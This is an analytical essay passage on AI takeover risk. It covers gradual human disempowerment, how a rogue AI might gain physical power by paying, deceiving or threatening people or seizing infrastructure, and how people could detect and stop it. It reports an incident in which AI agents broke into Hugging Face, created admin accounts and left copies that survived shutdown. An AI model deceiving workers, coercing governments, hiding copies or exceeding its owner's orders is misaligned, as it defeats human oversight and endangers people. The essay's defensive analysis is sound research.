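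Critch tells three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the third, banks automate to keep up. All three end the same way because companies that wait for human decisions lose business to those that don't. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Correcting or closing one company would likewise change little, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

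The ending is the hardest part to believe. People are good customers of these companies for years, and then they have to stop mattering as customers while governments fail to act on increasingly obvious signs. By the end of the third version, governments can't shut the web down without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them, but that doesn't explain why they waited so long.

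### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a more general explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
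3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Most consumers have money because somebody needs their labour. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere, and production shifts to serve whoever receives it. Early signs could mislead people, because in one simplified projection in the paper, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete.

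The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideologies that ruin their followers have usually died out with them or lost to less harmful ones, because ideas needed human minds to spread. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea could flourish even while harming the people who hold it. The spiral personas are a small example of text that spreads partly because models reproduce it easily.

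States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Automating the police and the civil service would make it safer for a government to ignore public anger, and would also make a coup easier. AI surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it began.

These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that replace their workers have more money to lobby for laws and promote public attitudes that favour replacing more. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. If a government made up for lost wages by paying everyone an income, people who used to fund the state would then depend on it, so Kulveit and colleagues say this would only shift the burden from the economy to politics.

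### A government that lives on AI profits

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country produces 100 units of output a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then doubles output, but wages fall to a tenth of the new total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
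| Tax from profits | 8 | 36 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 42 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

If the government spends 1 unit on schools, wages rise by 10% and profits stay the same. Before the change, this brings in 1.8 units of extra tax, so the schools pay for themselves. Afterwards, it brings in only 0.6. The government is much richer and can afford the schools more easily than ever, but they now cost more than they bring in, so it needs some other reason to educate its citizens.

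The example assumes that the government can tax the profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI belongs to a foreign company, which charges local firms a licence fee and books the money abroad. In the model, corporate tax collects almost nothing in the long run, and a tax on robots misses the part of the profits that lasts. A levy on digital services works best and brings in 3.7% of output. In the example, that would be 7.4 units, which together with the 6 from wages would give the government 13.4, or about half its old revenue. Only countries that own the AI, or can tax it effectively, would come to resemble oil states. Other governments might care about their citizens but be unable to pay for much.

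### What oil states can tell us

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that governments listen less to their citizens when they need them less. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, goes further and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil money has paid for a good deal of comfort. Those two countries fit the theory better as places where people receive benefits but have little say in government.

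Even the claim about political power is disputed. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that oil may harm democracy only in certain places or periods, such as after the price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one.

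A commenter on the essay series *The intelligence curse* defends the comparison by quoting the political scientist Terry Karl, who argued in 1997 that economies and institutions shape each other. This seems right, but it means the outcome depends on the institutions a country has when the money arrives. An established democracy might cope quite well with the change shown in the table.

The comparison with oil states may also be too mild, because an oil state still needs people to guard its rulers and an automated state might not. No country has yet relied mainly on AI for its income, so nobody can test this directly. The experience of oil states is much better evidence of a real risk than of an inevitable decline.

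### How much have people handed over?

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would show fairly directly whether a gradual loss of control had begun. Most of the available evidence doesn't measure such changes. The Remote Labor Index, for example, shows how much freelance work clients could delegate to AI, but not how much they have delegated.

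The best data on people giving up their own judgement come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The study used Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. It didn't count asking for help with a spreadsheet or losing a skill that one no longer needs.

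Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, the AI confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In other conversations, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, sent the AI's words almost unchanged and came back for the next message. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

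The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message because "it wasn't me". They found that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, which would be 18,000 cases a day at 100 million daily conversations. That rate is probably an underestimate, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. But the classifier was only roughly accurate. Over 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, on a scale with only four levels.

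In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who left ratings could explain that. Users also gave conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train models to win approval, they may therefore be training them to take over people's judgement. This is the gap Christiano described between what is measured and what is wanted.

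Even so, Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations, which don't directly measure whether a society is losing control. A person who follows a chatbot's bad relationship advice can still vote, and a company can automate its investment decisions without anyone confiding in a chatbot. The researchers, two of whom also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest the two problems could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. The chat logs don't show whether that is happening.

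### Could owners and voters stop it?

Tom Davidson, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that wages may disappear but points out that somebody will own the AI. If AI systems own nothing, all the income goes to people. If they earn wages, competition from new copies should push those wages down towards the cost of computing, and governments could tax whatever is left. Humanity as a whole would keep its influence, although a few people would become enormously rich and most might lose theirs.

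Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so this relies more on an institution that is itself under strain. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. Another reply, on Kulveit's behalf, is that losing property would become more harmful, because a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. I think this shows that most people would be more vulnerable, but not how the owners would lose control.

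Kulveit illustrates gradual loss of control with the British monarchy. Officials have collected customs in the king's name since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in the taxes and how the money was spent, but now he has almost no say in either. AI systems might likewise earn money in the name of people who no longer decide anything. But one reader objected that English kings lost power through conflict rather than gradual drift. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings had good reason to give way peacefully. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it also suggests that the change involves a fight.

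Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* similarly criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes things worse but leaving out feedback that might slow the decline, such as organised resistance. Following the historian Alex Roland, he argues that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He expects that fear of what AI may become could cause a sharp social break before the technology does. This is a good reason to doubt that humans would lose control smoothly, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because the side with automated police might win.

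Davidson also thinks that a slow danger gives voters and governments time to respond, with AI's help. Kulveit answers in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) that people keep moving the problem from one system to another. They expect the state to fix the economy, culture to restrain the state, and new laws or markets to fix culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all these systems would need people less at the same time. Davidson suggests that the state could get around this by giving everyone capital and requiring them to live on the returns, so that nobody depends on a new payment each year, though this would still require a government willing to leave that capital alone.

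### Customers and assistants

Competition rewards companies for pleasing customers as well as for cutting staff. Davidson argues that as long as people have the money, they will decide which films, ideas and companions succeed. On this view, people who fall for harmful products will visibly do worse, and others will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what customers want, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. The approval ratings in the chat logs give Kulveit some support, but they measure satisfaction in the moment, while Davidson's argument is about how people fare over years.

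AI assistants that really served their users would do a lot to help prevent a gradual loss of control. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. These leaders are few, and they would have strong reasons to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

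Kulveit asks whom the assistants would serve, since a powerful company or government will probably build the most capable ones. In his exchange with Davidson, he considers a government's AI. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would fight. Davidson replies that officials would see the first problem coming and change the AI's instructions. They might, but leaders already choose advisers who flatter them, and nothing would force them to choose a truthful AI.

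### What would count against it?

The argument is hard to refute because the early stages may look like success. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could grow richer and get better public services while losing influence, so prosperity isn't evidence against their argument. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* adds that they assume institutions serve people fairly well today. If institutions don't, a decline is harder to detect because people had less to lose.

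But parts of the argument can be tested. If wages fell to a small share of income in several countries, and those governments kept extending rights and services to people whose work they didn't need, that would cast serious doubt on the central claim. There is already some general evidence against it. AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* (2023) points out that people don't usually lose power by owning software that far outperforms them at some task. A company with a superhuman route planner still decides where its lorries go. But no earlier software could replace nearly everyone in the company, so past software can't settle the question.

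### Who would be in charge?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents, and not defined by any single event. This classification describes how control is lost but not who holds power afterward. A useful test of who holds power is who could still change course if they wanted to.

If the owners of the AI companies still control their AI systems, they can use AI to dominate everyone else. This differs from a coup only in that nobody had to plan it. By Davidson's arguments, it is the most likely result if AI systems reliably do what their owners want.

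If AI systems make the decisions and would keep making them whatever any human said, including the systems' owners, the outcome is an AI takeover even though no AI set out to achieve one. Such a takeover is much more likely if the systems are somewhat misaligned, as they are in Christiano's account.

The production web suggests that people could lose control without any AI system gaining it. Each company's AI might follow its instructions, and each owner might be able to change those instructions, but any owner who did so would go bankrupt and a competitor would take over the business. People could stop this competition only by acting together.

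## From computer access to physical power

If people gradually hand over their factories and power stations, AI gains control of them without having to seize them. An AI that takes power by stealth or force faces a harder problem. It may have money, stolen passwords and thousands of copies of itself, but it can't mine copper or replace a burnt-out transformer by sending messages alone. It has to get people or machines to do such work, and keep them doing it while other people try to stop it. It also can't simply eliminate humans, because without them the computers it runs on would soon fail.

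### Who keeps the machines running

An AI needs chips, the chips need electricity and cooling, and all of this equipment wears out. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people to keep them running. In the same piece, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, stresses how scattered the work is, with people needed at mines in Chile, up telephone poles and in the crawl spaces where fibre-optic cables join.

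Some of these people have knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies are short of chips, which gives them a strong financial reason to train AI on these skills. A capable enough AI could also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. That is plausible while people keep the power on, but an AI that had just killed the experts would have to learn while its supply of chips shrank.

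An AI that killed everyone too early would therefore destroy itself as well, as Cotra points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. How early is too early depends on how much of the work machines can do. Suppose that 30 million people now sustain the world's AI systems:

| Share of their work that machines take over | People still needed |
|---|---|
| None | 30 million |
| 90% | 3 million |
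| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Cotra worries most about the bottom of this range, because an AI that needs only a few thousand people might find enough willing helpers or coerce others. Lee doubts that the number would fall that low before robots can do practically everything, since the last 1% of the work is spread all over the world. The table assumes that the number of AI systems stays the same. If there were ten times as many systems, the number of people needed in each row would also be about ten times as high.

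### Ruling people before replacing them

An AI can dominate people long before it can do without their labour, because people who obey it can still do the work. Driving humanity extinct would require an economy that runs without human labour. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on humans for important physical work.

Lee is much more sceptical about robots, but he accepts a version of this. He imagines a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions, and people wear cameras and earpieces so it can tell them exactly what to do. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace human workers at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

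Workers would have some power to refuse. A strike at the power stations would threaten an AI's existence as well as its income. But strikers need electricity too, and an AI that controlled wages, food and messages could punish the first few people to stop work before the rest joined them. Human rulers have lived off unwilling subjects for thousands of years, but they relied on human soldiers and officials. An AI would need human enforcers or robots to do the same job.

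An AI's dependence on human labour is therefore a strong reason to doubt that it would wipe out humanity soon after escaping, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could take control.

### Paying, deceiving and threatening

The simplest way for an AI to get physical work done is to pay people to do it. A thousand workers at $30 an hour, working 2,000 hours a year, would cost $60 million a year. If a rogue AI could make hundreds of millions of dollars from fraud, as METR thought possible, it could employ several thousand people. Paying all 30 million workers in the example above would cost $1.8 trillion a year, but the AI wouldn't have to, because most of them would keep working for their current employers as long as the ordinary economy survived.

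Money could buy an AI a lot of help in a world that humans run, but it is less clear how money could buy control of that world. Hired workers can quit or obey the police instead, and a bank balance has value only while banks and courts honour it.

An AI could also deceive its workers about what they are building. Each person on a large project sees only a small part of it, and a contractor rarely asks why a client wants a warehouse. But big projects need land, permits, deliveries and a lot of electricity, so more people could notice something odd. The safest cover would be a project a company or government really wants, such as a new data centre. An AI with armed human allies could build more openly.

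Threats might seem better suited to an AI that needs people alive and working. An AI with access to weapons of mass destruction, or some other means of killing large numbers of people, could demand obedience from a government. Let H be the harm it threatens, p the probability that it would carry out the threat if the government refused, and C the cost of giving in. Ignoring the chance that it attacks anyway, the government does better to give in only if:

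p × H > C

If giving in would do 60 units of harm and the threatened disaster would do 100, giving in makes sense only if the government thinks the AI is more than 60% likely to carry out its threat. Any disaster terrible enough to make a country surrender its future would probably also wreck the power grid and chip factories the AI needs, so the government has good reason to think it is bluffing. A smaller threat is more believable but wins smaller concessions. Making any threat also reveals that a hostile AI exists. Nuclear-armed states have similarly found it much easier to deter attacks than to make other countries obey them. An AI's threats would be more believable if it had well-protected computers and its own power supply, but it would first have to get them.

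### Control of infrastructure

Computers run much of the equipment that supplies electricity and water, and AI agents have already shown they can break into a real company. An AI that gained access to a power company's controls might black out a city, or threaten to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants had to respond to a "robot insurgency". They concluded that most of the useful work had to be done before the crisis. They wanted more resilient infrastructure, a detailed plan, and the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly.

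Stopping a machine is far easier than keeping it running for years. An intruder can switch off a substation from another continent, but someone has to go there to replace a failed part. The AI's computers may also depend on the grid it attacks. An AI could use control of infrastructure to strengthen a threat or help one human faction against another, but it would still need repair crews.

### RAND's study of extinction

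In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, Michael Vermeer's team tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

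They examined three threats. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusions, which differ considerably:

| Threat | Could an AI use it to cause extinction? | Main obstacle or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | Some people would survive even if every warhead exploded |
| Engineered disease | The team couldn't rule it out | Isolated communities would escape infection |
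| Deliberate heating of the planet | The threat is real in principle | It is unclear what AI would contribute, and the preparations would be hard to hide |

Survivors are what make extinction so difficult. There are about 8.2 billion people, so a disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave 820,000, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would have to find and kill the survivors after most of the people who maintained its computers had died. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

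- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to. He describes extinction as very hard to bring about but "not completely out of the realm of possibility".

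The aim is the condition most open to question. It makes sense for the threats the team studied, since none of those scenarios could happen by accident. But Bales's argument about resources suggests that an AI economy that no longer needed people could take over their farmland and water without caring whether they died. The study also covers mainly known dangers and mostly considers them separately, although RAND accepts that a combination would be more dangerous. It is even less reassuring about takeover, because an AI that left 820,000 powerless survivors would have failed by its standard.

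### Could an AI invent its way out?

In a well-known scenario, Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could overcome its need for human labour by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements. People would unknowingly help to make the first ones, which could then multiply and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so a flaw in the plan wouldn't refute his wider argument. The scenario is still a useful test of how much an AI could achieve by thought alone, because it leaves little time for experiments.

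*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, describes scientists' attempt to build something similar. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration began work on assembling objects from diamond-like materials, atom by atom. It hoped to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030. Nearly all its members were theorists. In one simulation, a tool that was supposed to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five. In a later, more advanced simulation, the same tool succeeded every time.

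Only an experiment could settle the matter, and the project's one experimental team never got far enough to run it. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, the team could not have checked whether it had placed an atom correctly. The theorists had calculated which tool would work best, but their calculations didn't help with this problem. The team moved to silicon, which is easier to work with, and built a tiny mechanical switch.

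More intelligence would help, but simulation has mathematical limits. To describe the exact quantum state of N electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction, a computer has to store about 10³ᴺ numbers. For 30 electrons that is 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. With one common kind, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a million times as much computing power can simulate only 100 times as many electrons, and the errors in the approximation remain. A superintelligence might find much better approximations, but it would still need measurements to know when to trust them.

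Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the question was whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years, not how fast ordinary human science could do it. He put the chance of a very powerful nanofactory of some kind at about 50%, but of a diamond-like one at only about 5%. titotal agreed that self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria are very likely possible, but expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because human laboratories work at a human pace and people would need years to build an automated one. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences with an obedient nation serving them might build such a laboratory in a year or two. titotal thought this unrealistic, because the superintelligences might betray one another and some of the people would surely tell others.

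Neither side has good grounds for its numbers, as Kokotajlo admitted. titotal estimates that the technology is at least 60 years away, if it ever arrives, but this assumes the current rate of research and so doesn't answer Kokotajlo's question. The obedient nation matters more than the numbers, because an AI that commands a nation's workers and laboratories already has physical power, so the molecular machines can't be what gave it that power. The machines might later let it do without the workers, which would make extinction more likely. The failure on diamond is good evidence against the version in which a newly escaped AI gets nearly everything right by thinking, but only weak evidence about what an AI could develop after years of experiments.

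### What robots can do now

Robots offer a more ordinary way to replace human workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes robots that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. They learn from recordings of people operating machines by remote control. General-purpose language models can also run robot arms and fly drones, and hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots. But even a robot that rarely makes mistakes may need a person nearby. If it packed one part a minute and got 95% of them right, it would fail 24 times in an eight-hour shift.

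Researchers disagree about whether robots are held back more by their control systems or by their bodies. Cotra suspects the control systems, and Binder gives some good evidence for this view. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work when something intelligent controls them.

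Lee thinks human hands are still far better than robotic ones. His more practical objection is that a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Six years ago he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company that makes them has grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

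Durability matters even more if robots have to repair one another. If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes another robot 25 hours, a quarter of all robot labour goes on repairs. If each repair takes 100 hours, no labour is left for anything else. Binder's examples show that a machine can do a job, but an economy without people also needs machines that can keep doing it for long enough between repairs.

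There are also very few humanoid robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The tightest limit on further growth is the supply of precision gearboxes. A typical humanoid needs six gearboxes of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for only 500,000 robots. If robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary human managers are in charge.

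Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025) that a hostile AI might use a hack or a software update to take control of millions of robots that people had already bought. They suggest making robots more specialised, so that each could do less harm if an AI took it over. Specialisation already limits what an AI could gain this way. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, but most were vacuum cleaners, which can't do jobs such as maintaining a power station. The danger would be much greater if millions of households and factories owned robots with dexterous hands.

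### Building an economy without people

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. At a minimum, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the data centres. To keep growing, the AI systems would also have to mine raw materials, make chips from them, and build new data centres and power stations. Over time they would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

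Binder estimates how quickly such an economy could grow once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced, he finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. A version with only one product shows why. If a given stock of machines can make r times its own worth of new machines in a year, after wear and tear, and the economy reinvests a share s of what it makes, then:

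doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + s × r)

With r = 1 and s = 1, the economy doubles in a year. If it reinvests only half, it doubles in about 20 months, which is also Binder's figure. Growth is much slower today because there would be nobody to operate the extra machines.

The start would be slower too. Even with suitable AI, Binder expects the economy to take several years to double for the first time, because there are so few robots and tools for making them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. He also calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot hardly ever breaks down. A robot that did only a quarter as much useful work would take about 24 weeks to pay for itself, which would still make it an excellent investment.

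But fast growth doesn't require self-sufficiency. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Lee expects roughly this kind of economy, in which specialised machines do 95% to 99% of a job and a person does the rest. Such an economy could be very productive and still fail if the people disappeared.

Estimates of when AI could manage without anyone differ widely:

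| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | | Less than 10% |
| Median estimate | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | | 10% to 20% |

Cotra's estimate includes the chance that a superintelligence will invent something better than robots, so part of the gap comes from the same disagreement that divided Kokotajlo and titotal. The rest comes mostly from disagreement about how quickly robots will become cheap and durable. Cotra and Lee agree on much of what to watch over the next few years, including the quality of robotic hands and the number of humanoids that factories make. Cotra also wants someone to track how many people the AI supply chain needs.

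In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages of automation. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep an industry going without people. At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", people only hinder the work. She thinks AI research may be close to adequacy, but no major industry has reached it, and farming, for example, would stop completely without farmers. An AI couldn't safely wipe out humanity until the whole system that produces AI had reached at least adequacy. By the time that system reached supremacy, Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military, which would make a takeover trivial for AI systems that attempted one.

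Companies and governments have their own reasons to build this economy. Cotra expects chip manufacturers and AI companies to automate as fast as they can, and Binder argues that a country that refused to automate would fall far behind one that did. A patient AI might therefore need only to keep people's trust while they built and connected the robots, without ever needing a secret factory or a molecular machine. This work might take less than ten years if Cotra is right and about fifty if Lee is.

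## How people and rival AI systems could stop an attempt

If an AI waits ten or fifty years for people to build its robots, they have that long to catch it. Most takeover scenarios describe the AI's moves in detail but barely cover the response from people, who have police, armies, banks, engineers and AI systems of their own. To stop an attempt, people would have to notice it, work out who or what was behind it, cut off the AI's money and computers, and protect whatever it attacked. If this failed, they would still have a few drastic measures left.

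### Noticing an attack and tracing it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion of July 2026 with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The pattern across several alerts revealed the intruder. Finding out whose AI agents were responsible took longer. On 20 July the company's chief, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that it had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop", but no human had ordered the attack.

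OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened by sharing what each had found. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced, and its own investigation had found the same outside account. This worked because OpenAI, the agents' owner, got in touch. A criminal gang or a hostile government would have kept quiet, and an AI running on stolen computers would have no owner to come forward.

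Misidentifying the attacker can be dangerous, because the right response to one attacker may be wrong for another. RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran four times starting in spring 2025, was partly about this problem. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior members of the National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president.

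In the first round, a cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. If China was responsible, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

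The second round was set a week later. By then investigators knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The players still didn't know the agents' goals, their next targets or which systems were most exposed. They also didn't know what to unplug first, or how that would affect the people who relied on it. All four groups wanted to strike back but weren't sure how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. Some players thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

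In the end the players favoured steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They would better defend vital infrastructure and military communications, isolate suspect data centres, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a private channel for discussing rogue AI with China, set up before any crisis.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so far. But the designers had decided how far the agents would spread, so this isn't evidence about real agents. The confusion over the culprit is more informative, because two real companies experienced a milder version of it a year later.

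### Cutting off money and computers

A rogue AI has to rent, buy or steal the chips it runs on, and banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and cloud companies can make this harder by checking their customers' identities. Governments could also track the most powerful chips, much as they track nuclear material, by recording shipments and stocks and requiring chips that can report their location. These measures would work best against a large model that needs several top-end servers close together, and would do little to stop a small model running on hijacked household devices.

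METR thought a rogue AI population could avoid shutdown by hiding in many small clusters, and experience with cybercrime supports this. Some large networks of hijacked computers have stayed active for years, and after police closed the online drug market Silk Road, similar markets appeared within months. An AI with copies in many countries could survive wherever police were weak or an official took bribes.

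But the police could stop the population from growing without finding every copy, as long as they shut copies down faster than the AI added them. Suppose that 1,000 copies add 10% to their number each week. If shutdowns remove 15% a week, about 70 copies remain after a year, compared with about 12,600 if shutdowns remove only 5%. The last 70 would probably be the best hidden, so the decline would slow and a few copies might survive, as old computer viruses do.

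Even a company that owns an AI system can miss a copy when shutting it down. On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts its agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything from the main model's family. Six days later they shut down another version they had since found on computers the company controlled.

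### Making targets harder to attack

Some defences can work even against a more intelligent attacker. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, point out that a superintelligence would still have to obey mathematics and physics. One of their examples is the one-time pad, an encryption method. Alice shifts each letter of a ten-letter message to Bob by a random amount that only the two of them know, and never reuses the list of shifts. An eavesdropper can turn the encrypted text into any ten-letter message by assuming suitable shifts, and greater intelligence doesn't help because nothing in the text indicates which message is real.

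The eavesdropper could steal the list, or persuade Bob to read it out. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore suggest adding layers, such as keeping secrets off networked computers and requiring several people to approve anything important. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each of five people, and they decide independently, its chance of persuading all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation doesn't apply if one forged order from their boss can fool all five. Every failed attempt also gives someone a reason to raise the alarm.

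*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* replies that humans have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached computers that had no internet connection. Such breaches don't make the safeguards useless, but they count against the suggestion that existing ones might keep out an AI of any intelligence. The essay's more serious objection is that an attacker could use weapons, food, water, power stations or driverless cars, and protecting them all could take years that a sudden jump in AI abilities wouldn't allow. The essay still favours hardening these targets, because doing so would also protect people from an AI controlled by a dictator or a careless hobbyist.

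### Who gains when both sides have AI

An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them. AI makes flaws easier for both to find. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that this often helps defenders more, since they can search their own systems and fix the flaws before anyone attacks. In a 2025 contest held by DARPA, a US military research agency, AI systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 68%, at an average cost of $152 per task.

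A fix protects only those who install it, however. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using, while attackers took an average of five days to exploit a newly announced flaw. If organisations install fixes at a steady rate, so that half of them have done so after h days, and attackers strike after a days, then:

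share still exposed = 2^(−a/h)

With a = 5 and h = 55, about 94% are still exposed when the attack comes. If AI cut h to 5 days and a to 1 day, defenders would be 11 times as fast and attackers only 5 times, yet 87% would still be exposed. Defenders would need to cut h to about the length of a for even half to be safe in time. Hospitals and water companies will find that especially hard, because they can't simply switch their systems off to update them.

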